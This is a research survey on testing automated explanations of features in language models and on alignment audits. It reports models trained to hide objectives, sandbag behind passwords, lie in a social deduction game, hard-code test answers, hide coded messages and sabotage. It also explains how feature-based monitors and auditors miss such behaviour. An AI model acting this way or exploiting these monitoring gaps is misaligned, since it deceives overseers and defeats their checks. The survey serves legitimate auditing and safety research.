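$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $H$ is the list of activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the auditor's change to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the sensitivity of the output $F$ to a small change in each activation. One backward pass through the model gives all the sensitivities for a prompt. Among features whose removal had any effect, this estimate predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a regression of the output on the feature's activity. The regression did worse than chance probably because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for features inactive there. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so it can help an auditor choose which units to test but can't replace the test.

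### Ablation scoring

OpenAI's ablation scoring puts the simulator's predictions into the subject model:

1. Run the subject model on a text and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again with the unit's activity replaced by the simulated activity, and measure how much the probabilities change.
3. Run it a third time with the unit fixed at its average activity, and measure the change again.
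4. Average both changes over many texts, divide the first average by the second, and subtract the result from 1.

Atkinson and Feucht give the formula:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

The normal output probabilities on text $x$ are $m(x)$. The unit is $n$, its simulated activity is $s(x)$, and its average activity over all tokens is $\mu$. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over the tokens of the text. The divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, from 0 bits for identical sets to 1 bit for sets with no outcome in common. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

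Suppose the simulated activity changes the output by 0.002 bits on average, and the constant activity changes it by 0.010 bits. The score is $1 - 0.002/0.010$, or 0.8. A score of 0 means the explanation preserves the output no better than the constant activity does, and a negative score means it does worse. If the unit hardly affects the output, both averages are close to zero, so the score is unstable.

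Ablation scoring gives the most weight to the activity that matters most to the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng) uses it for image models and reports scores more than three times as high for its weighted lists of concepts as for earlier explanations. But a high score doesn't show what the unit does. The label "full stops" would score close to 1 whether the neuron capitalises words or counts sentences, because the simulator would reproduce its activity in both cases.

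Rare inputs also have little influence on this score. Since the divergence can't exceed 1 bit, an input that occurs in one text in a million can add at most 0.000001 bits to either average. Suppose fixing a "recipes" unit at its average changes the output by 0.001 bits, and the label is perfect on ordinary text. The label would then score at least 0.999 even if the unit completely changed the model's answers to one-in-a-million questions about explosives.

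### Swapping a unit's value between two inputs

Huang and colleagues use interchange interventions to test the more specific claim that a unit carries the concept in its label to the output. Their example uses a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is". The model must already complete this prompt correctly, so that a failure can't be due to bad arithmetic.

1. Run the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's value.
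2. Run it on a base input, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control the year in this task.

With $b$ for the base input, $s$ for the source input, $z$ for the recorded value of neuron $a$ and $\tau$ for the answer, the claim is that

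$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)\qquad\text{for all } b \text{ and } s \text{ in the test.}$$

Huang and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 XL covered six concepts, including numbers, locations and people's names. The tasks included converting miles into kilometres and naming a country's capital. They used two tasks for each concept because neurons with the same label can have different functions. For example, an early neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number, while a later one might compare two numbers.

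For each task, they formed 256 pairs of inputs and swapped the values of 1% to 100% of the tested neurons at once, or 64 to 6,400 neurons in a single layer. They chose the neurons at random, by the score of a GPT-4 explanation that named the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activity followed the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as the random ones. Those chosen for numbers had more effect than random neurons, but far less than neurons chosen by activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

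The neurons chosen by activity succeeded, which suggests that inaccurate labels were much of the problem. This fits the low precision and recall of even OpenAI's best explanations. The comparison favoured those neurons somewhat, because the researchers chose them using the test inputs. Swapping enough first-layer neurons may also be close to swapping the word itself, so a large effect there is weak evidence of how the model uses the concept later.

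### When changing one unit has no effect

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever unit A or unit B is active, and weapons requests activate both. Setting only one unit to zero leaves these refusals unchanged, and the model stops refusing only when both are set to zero. An auditor who tested one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither causes the refusals.

A null result can also occur because a concept is spread over many units. If 100 neurons contribute equally to the model's representation of 2023, setting one of them to its value for 2000 leaves the other 99 unchanged. A null result therefore shows only that the behaviour on the tested inputs doesn't depend on that unit alone. Huang and colleagues count failed tasks as evidence against an explanation, though they note that some untested task might still succeed. Failed tasks are reasonable evidence against the claim that one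 neuron carries the concept, but much weaker evidence that the neuron contributes nothing.

An auditor can get more information by activating a unit where its substitutes are inactive. In the example, activating A on a harmless question would make the model refuse. Recording probabilities also helps, since a drop in the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.97 would not show up in a list of answers. The auditor can also change groups of units and compare the effect with that of changing random groups of the same size. Nobody can test every group, as a dictionary of 131,000 features contains about 8.6 billion pairs. In GPT-2 XL, using labels to choose which groups to test was hardly better than choosing at random.

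### Explanation quality for the most influential features

An auditor with limited time might start with the features whose removal does the most damage. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether those features have good explanations. They trained sparse autoencoders on eight models and ranked the features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's text predictions. They then compared explanations of the 100 most damaging features with explanations of 100 random ones.

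The table gives average detection scores, measured as ranking probabilities, so guessing would give 0.5. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the explanations and Mistral-Small-24B scored them. The last two columns are for autoencoders trained after a correction described below.

| Subject model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, corrected | Random, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 | 0.753 | 0.727 | 0.757 |
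| Pythia-160M | 0.566 | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 | 0.812 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 | 0.789 | 0.722 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 | 0.819 | 0.742 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.806 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.833 | 0.768 | 0.801 |

In the first five models, the most damaging features had much worse explanations than random features did, and some of their average scores were close to chance. The difference was small in the Gemma models and slightly reversed in Llama. When the two language models swapped roles, the five large gaps shrank but didn't disappear. GPT-2's gap, for example, fell from 0.28 to 0.05.

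Massive activations seem to cause most of this. These are extremely large values in a few positions of the activation list, on a few tokens. They can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. The autoencoder often rebuilds that direction from dozens of features, each of which also adds an unwanted contribution in other directions that the rest cancel out. Setting one of these features to zero removes its share of the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, even if the feature doesn't represent a nameable concept. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Most of these features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match when Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder from a different one.

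The correction removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards. This reduces the average gap between random and most damaging features across the eight models from 0.16 to 0.04. Features that matter more may still be slightly harder to explain, but most of the original gap came from how the autoencoders handled one direction. The remaining gap is uncertain because the explanation test used only one autoencoder and one layer per model, and the corrected autoencoders have different features.

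How much a feature damages predictions of ordinary text can also be a poor guide to its effect on a particular behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five features chosen from the 50 most damaging. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. When they left features aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, it worked about 65% of the time with or without this exclusion. An auditor investigating refusals should therefore rank features by their effect on refusals rather than on ordinary text.

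### Explanations written from a unit's effects

Instead of checking an activation-based label against the unit's effect, an explainer can write the label from the effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of doing this. The first, VocabProj, multiplies a feature's direction $v_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores:

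$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f).$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The highest entries of $w$ are for tokens the feature makes more likely, and the lowest for tokens it makes less likely. The second method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activity on 32 random passages and records which token scores change most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini writes a description from the resulting list of tokens.

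To test the descriptions, the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same for two random features, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from the main stream of activations in Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Source of the description | Correct choices |
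|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 54.9% |

Assuming the judge recognised some features from their descriptions and guessed the rest, it recognised about 24% from activation-based descriptions and 35% from VocabProj descriptions. So output-based descriptions are better for this purpose, but most still didn't identify the feature's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy. For the Gemma model, combining activation-based and output-based evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%, both on this test and on a test of what activates the feature.

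Descriptions of what activates a feature and of what it causes can differ in ways that matter to an auditor. One feature activates on text about business competition and finance but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone searching activation-based labels for violence would miss it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand and found them similar for 41%. For 23% the output description was more general, for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that Paulo and colleagues had earlier found a negative correlation between several activation-based scores and an intervention-based score.

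Output-based descriptions can also help with rare inputs, because nobody has to first find a text that activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active in a public database's sample and used the output-based descriptions and token lists to write prompts for them. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main stream of activations and 9% of those from inside the layers' feed-forward blocks. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after a start-of-text marker, unlike a normal user message. Such prompts show that a feature can become active, but an auditor would still have to find out whether realistic requests activate it.

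These methods work best for effects tied to particular words. A feature that makes the model less careful, for example, might not correspond to any obvious list of tokens. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method without token lists, in which researchers insert a feature's direction into the image-processing part of a model, give the model a blank white image and ask it to describe what it sees. The model that contains the feature also writes the description, so an auditor who suspects that model of deception would need to check the description independently.

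A feature's effect may also depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how consistent effects are across contexts, and cites earlier work in which steering sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. A description based on continuations of "I think" may therefore be wrong about what the feature does in a conversation about weapons. An auditor can check by changing the feature during such conversations, including some with the request disguised as fiction, and measuring the effect in each separately. An average could be close to zero even if the feature makes refusal more likely in half the conversations and less likely in the other half.

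## What audits that used labelled units have found

Precision, recall and causal effect describe a single unit, but an auditor wants to know whether the whole model has a problem. One way to test whether labels help with this is to give them to auditors and see whether they find more problems. Researchers can check the auditors' answers only if they already know what is wrong with the model, so they usually train a hidden behaviour into a test model and ask auditors to identify it. In all the audits below, the labelled units are sparse autoencoder features.

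### Finding planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, a second model that grades answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Features apparently helped, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But features are only one of several techniques used in audits of this kind, along with behavioural tests and data analysis, according to *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026). The three successes therefore don't show how much the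 features added, and a team that already knows the objective can't repeat the audit without them for comparison.

A language model can repeat an audit as often as needed because each run starts with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues used one as the auditor in AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, each in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the behaviour. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger, such as giving only positive feedback when the user is an Anthropic researcher. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

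The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of test model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
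| User simulation, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the test model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user simulation, it writes the user's message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. None of these tools requires access to the model's activations. They helped only when another language model supplied 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, because the auditor used the tools poorly on its own.

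Features gave little benefit on any type of test model. Sheshadri and colleagues also averaged the results of all five tools that use a model's internals, including features. On models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had been trained on documents, but left it at about 34% when they had been trained on conversations. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

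Features clearly helped with one behaviour. A test model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific legislation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features. Sheshadri and colleagues write in a post about the benchmark that the active features had labels such as "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". These labels led the auditor to ask about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. This shows how labels can raise a suspicion that an auditor can check by other means. However, text completion and prefilling with automatic prompts each led to the right answer in 15 of 16 audits. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did so in 14.

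### Why the features helped so little

One possible reason is that the auditor couldn't choose which text the features were measured on. The tool always returned the features that were active on the same 50 general prompts, which asked the model about itself, for instance what it would reveal in a debug mode. A feature that responds to a rare trigger may not have been active on any of them. Even a random sample of 50 user messages would have a 95% chance of not containing a trigger that occurs in one message in 1,000.

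The results for the model that favours Anthropic researchers fit this explanation. None of the tools that use a model's internals helped the auditor find the behaviour. User simulation with automatic prompts helped the auditor find it in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the one trained on conversations. Both models had the weaker training against confession. The test model wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, which revealed the trigger. An auditor could measure the features on simulated messages like these instead of on a fixed list, which would make features tied to the trigger more likely to become active.

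The 50 prompts can explain at most part of this success. The behaviour about AI regulation also has a trigger, yet the relevant features were active on the general prompts. The training included 40,000 documents about the behaviour, which probably left traces in the model's activity on unrelated text. The success may therefore not carry over to a real model with a rare behaviour that nobody trained into it so heavily.

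The dictionary may also have been unsuitable. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing dictionary and its labels, which were made for the original Llama model. If the extra training created a new direction in a test model, the dictionary might not have a feature for it.

The filtering could have removed useful features too. At each token, the tool took the 50 most active features. A language model then read their labels and discarded features whose labels described grammar or other low-level patterns. It also discarded any token at which the remaining labels had no common theme. Without some filtering, the lists would have been too long and noisy to use, but the filter depends on accurate labels. One of the test models hides messages about AI welfare in its output as numerical character codes. A feature for such codes might well have a label that looks low-level, and the auditor would never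 see it.

Even a relevant label didn't always help. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that stores the expected test answers. Its active features included one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't test for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to guess the behaviour from the evidence. A stronger auditor might guess better.

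Results from test models also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 test models from two open models of about a billion parameters each to show one of three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods, tuned so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They found "little valid signal" from sparse autoencoders and left them out of the main results.

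Four other methods, including activation oracles, sometimes revealed the behaviour, but their success varied greatly with how the model had been trained. Behaviours were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues had mixed them into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding them afterwards. They were usually harder still to find in clean models that had learned the behaviour from another test model's conversations. The study can't show which kinds of training make a behaviour harder to find using features, because features revealed so little overall and the models were about 70 times smaller than the one in AuditBench. But it suggests that the teams in the 2025 audit succeeded partly because of how Marks and colleagues had trained the model.

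Wu and Che tried to make the relevant feature easier to find by comparing the test model with other models. They first trained one dictionary on four reference models together. They then rebuilt the activations $h(x)$ of a fifth model as well as they could from the activity $z(x)$ of the shared features, using a fitted matrix $D$, and trained a second sparse autoencoder on what remained:

$$r(x) = h(x) - D\,z(x).$$

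If a planted behaviour is unusual, its features should be in the remainder $r(x)$. Wu and Che planted behaviours such as promoting a fictional dessert brand in two models, Mistral and Qwen. In all six runs of their ranking test, the feature for the planted behaviour came first. On Mistral, they also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the test model alone, and the behaviour did not rank first.

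But the remainder contains much more than unusual behaviour. The shared features did not account for 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's, compared with 31% to 53% for the reference models. A behaviour that all the reference models share also wouldn't stand out. Wu and Che added the behaviours with a small amount of extra training, which may have made them unusually easy to separate from the rest. They treat automatic labels as hypotheses and check them with new examples, altered prompts and experiments that change the features.

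### Features labelled "deception"

An auditor who monitors a feature because of its alarming label needs that feature to activate when the problem occurs. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this for lying. They wrote a transcript of a social deduction game in which the model is secretly the Fascist leader and the other players demand to know which side it is on. If the model tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

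DeLeeuw and colleagues then checked several features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. They used examples from the game and a few from an earlier experiment on insider trading.

| Label | Activity in the examples of deception |
|---|---|
| "secrecy in interactions" | Reliably active |
| "deception and betrayal" | Inactive in most |
| "falsehoods in political speech" | Inactive in most |
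| "deception and manipulation" | Inactive in most |
| "misinformation in news contexts" | Inactive in most |

The last four features would have missed most of these examples if used as a monitor for lies. Their labels could still be accurate, because a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" might respond to text about deception, such as a novel with a traitor in it. The lie in the game is a short claim to be a Liberal, which looks exactly like an honest player's answer. An explainer that is given only the top excerpts may be unable to determine whether a feature responds to deception as a subject or to the model's own deception, because the two usually occur together in ordinary text.

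The active feature is ambiguous too, because its label, "secrecy in interactions", also describes the game itself, in which every player has a secret role. An auditor could test whether the feature tracks the lie by using the same transcript but assigning the model the role of an honest Liberal. If the feature is just as active when the model tells the truth, it isn't specific to lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by changing the activity of features in Llama 3.3 70B. They raised and lowered more than 100 features labelled as related to deception, but the model still lied about its side. Suppressing a feature labelled "bananas and banana-related concepts" did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some topics. The failure with deception could mean that the labels are wrong or that other features can produce the same lie.

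DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that these results are preliminary. Each model played between 2 and 30 games, and the games are better evidence of whether models can be made to lie than of how often a feature misses a lie. Estimating a miss rate for each feature would require many examples of lies and matching honest answers.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues analysed feature activity without using the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared each feature's average activity on prompts where the model made the trade with its average activity on prompts where the model refused. In their plots, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation" and "quantity fields in structured data", so searching the labels for words like "deception" or "fraud" would not have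 found these features.

The separation is hard to interpret. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would differ between the groups by chance. The prompts also differed in wording, and the features may have responded to that rather than to anything about the decision. A test on new prompts, with the features fixed in advance, would show whether the separation was due to chance, but not whether it was due to wording.

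### False alarms

Neither AuditBench nor the 2025 audit measured how often auditors accuse a harmless model, because every test model had a planted behaviour. AuditBench also gives the auditor ten guesses, and nine can be wrong without penalty if the tenth is right. This is reasonable for measuring how well a tool helps an auditor form suspicions, but a real auditor also has to decide whether there is a problem.

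*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models among those audited. A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities during a test, which could lead an auditor to underestimate its danger. In the study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models and another audited them. Two of the models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, while the other three hid nothing. To mislead the auditors, the first team could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

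In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. They called all three harmless models sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. They had relied heavily on reading transcripts, and the harmless models' odd habits made them look suspicious. In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

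The auditors did not use features in either phase, but they did use probes trained to detect deception. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models on many tests. However, double negatives set off false alarms, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret and trust. The most effective technique was training each model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

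After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, knowing which models were sandbagging. They list the method among those that showed promise, but found no strong evidence that the auditors would have won by using it. They also warn that success after the game is weak evidence of what would have worked during it. This warning is especially relevant to features with suggestive labels. An active feature labelled "pretending not to know" looks like confirmation to an auditor who already knows that the model is sandbagging, but the same feature might be active on a harmless model, where nobody would think to report it.

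An accurate label can still cause a false alarm. Suppose a feature labelled "text that looks like a test" is active on every question in an evaluation. The feature is responding correctly, because the questions do look like a test, but its activity doesn't show that the model will behave differently as a result. The auditor could run the same questions through an earlier version of the model that is known to be harmless. If the feature is equally active there, its activity is no reason to suspect the new version.

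An auditor who tests many features can also get alarming results by chance. Suppose the auditor compares the activity of 100 features with deception-related labels in two harmless models, and counts a difference as significant if it would occur by chance only 5% of the time. On average, five features will differ significantly. If the features are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will, and its label will sound alarming because the auditor tested only features with deception-related labels.

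It helps to test an equal number of features with unrelated labels. If 12 of 100 deception features are significantly more active in the suspect model, but so are 11 of 100 features about gardening, sport and cookery, the models probably differ in some general way. The auditor should choose both sets and the threshold before looking at the activity.

If sandbagging is rare, even a fairly good test can be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and suggestive features are unusually active in 80% of those and 30% of the harmless ones. Using these features as the test would correctly flag 40 models and wrongly flag 285, so only about 12% of the flagged models would be sandbagging. Nobody knows the real rates, and Taylor and colleagues say their ten test models, including those from a trial game, are too few to estimate them.

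False alarms also take time that an auditor could spend on better leads. In AuditBench, steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to problems it didn't have. The auditor followed these leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Summaries from Petri likewise led the auditor to investigate self-preservation, an idea it almost never considered without them. Neither tool uses feature labels, but a list of alarming labels could distract an auditor in the same way.

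### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. One kind of test model gives clues about a secret word, and an auditor can find the word by looking for concepts that are active in the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. Natural behaviours may not be as obvious.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help explain natural behaviours. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model pick out unexpected answers. An agent then edited the prompt in various ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

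One of the behaviours was a mistake that Gemma 3 27B made in explaining a piece of code. A function had parameters called "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments for a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. In some conditions Claude could also use a tool that reads the model's activations. One such tool returned the 15 most active features,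 with their labels, at each of up to 32 tokens. Claude could use it up to five times per claim, and so see as many as 2,400 labels.

Claude predicted the results no better with labelled features than from the conversation alone. It also did no better with activation oracles or with natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in free text. The results were similar when the model studied was Qwen3-8B, when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the number of tokens and tool calls varied. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. A weak auditor is therefore unlikely to explain these results, though it may explain those in AuditBench.

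The tools influenced the predictions, but missing or misleading evidence in some cases offset helpful evidence in others. Their output almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour. The conversation already contained both, but the tools almost never supplied the connection between them, which Claude needed. For natural-language autoencoders, Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the true claims.

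Feature labels are even less suited to this, because each label describes the activity of one feature. If one active feature is labelled "parameter names" and another "numerical ranges", the auditor wouldn't know whether renaming the parameters would change the stated range, even if both labels are correct.

Claude was not allowed to change the prompt or the activations, since that would have amounted to running the experiment. This made the test harder, and it means the study doesn't show how useful labels are for choosing what to change. The test was easier in that Claude always received a conversation that contained the behaviour and a specific claim about its cause. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has neither. Features might be more useful for suggesting possible causes than for judging them, but the evidence for this is thin. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published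 cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude could have guessed each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Most of the natural behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More complex behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer features. No comparable test exists for complex behaviour yet, because its true cause is much harder to establish.

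### Audits before a model's release

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) announced automated auditors that had uncovered hidden goals in tests and were helping to audit the company's own models, such as Claude 4. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) later tested Anthropic's pre-release procedure by having a person and an automated auditor examine five models together. They identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is a better result than in the sandbagging game, but the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. The test also evaluated the procedure as a whole, so it doesn't measure what labelled features contribute.

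More detailed claims about a model's internals appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describe using interpretability tools to look for things absent from the model's output, such as awareness that it is being tested or reasoning about how a grader will score it. No one can independently check what the tools find, and most of the examples include a caution about how far to trust them.

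Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, write in a post about their study that the company frequently uses tools like the ones they tested, which include sparse autoencoders. Their main criticism is that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who has only read the transcript. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the tool revealed something new or repeated what was already visible. A developer could fix this fairly easily by giving the transcript to a second investigator without the tool's output and publishing both sets of conclusions.

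Another problem is that researchers often read the activations after the model has acted. A feature labelled "concealment" that is active at that point may represent what the model has just done rather than an earlier intention. An auditor who wants evidence of intent should read the activations on tokens before the action and compare them with activations at the same point in runs where the model behaved well.

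Many claims in system cards are about what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim is reassuring only if the belief caused the behaviour, so that the model would have stopped had it known that the bypass was forbidden. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive evidence until somebody tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. The results of such tests can be difficult to interpret. If an auditor added a sentence to the prompt forbidding the bypass and the model then behaved well, the sentence might have corrected a misunderstanding, or it might have warned the model that somebody was watching.
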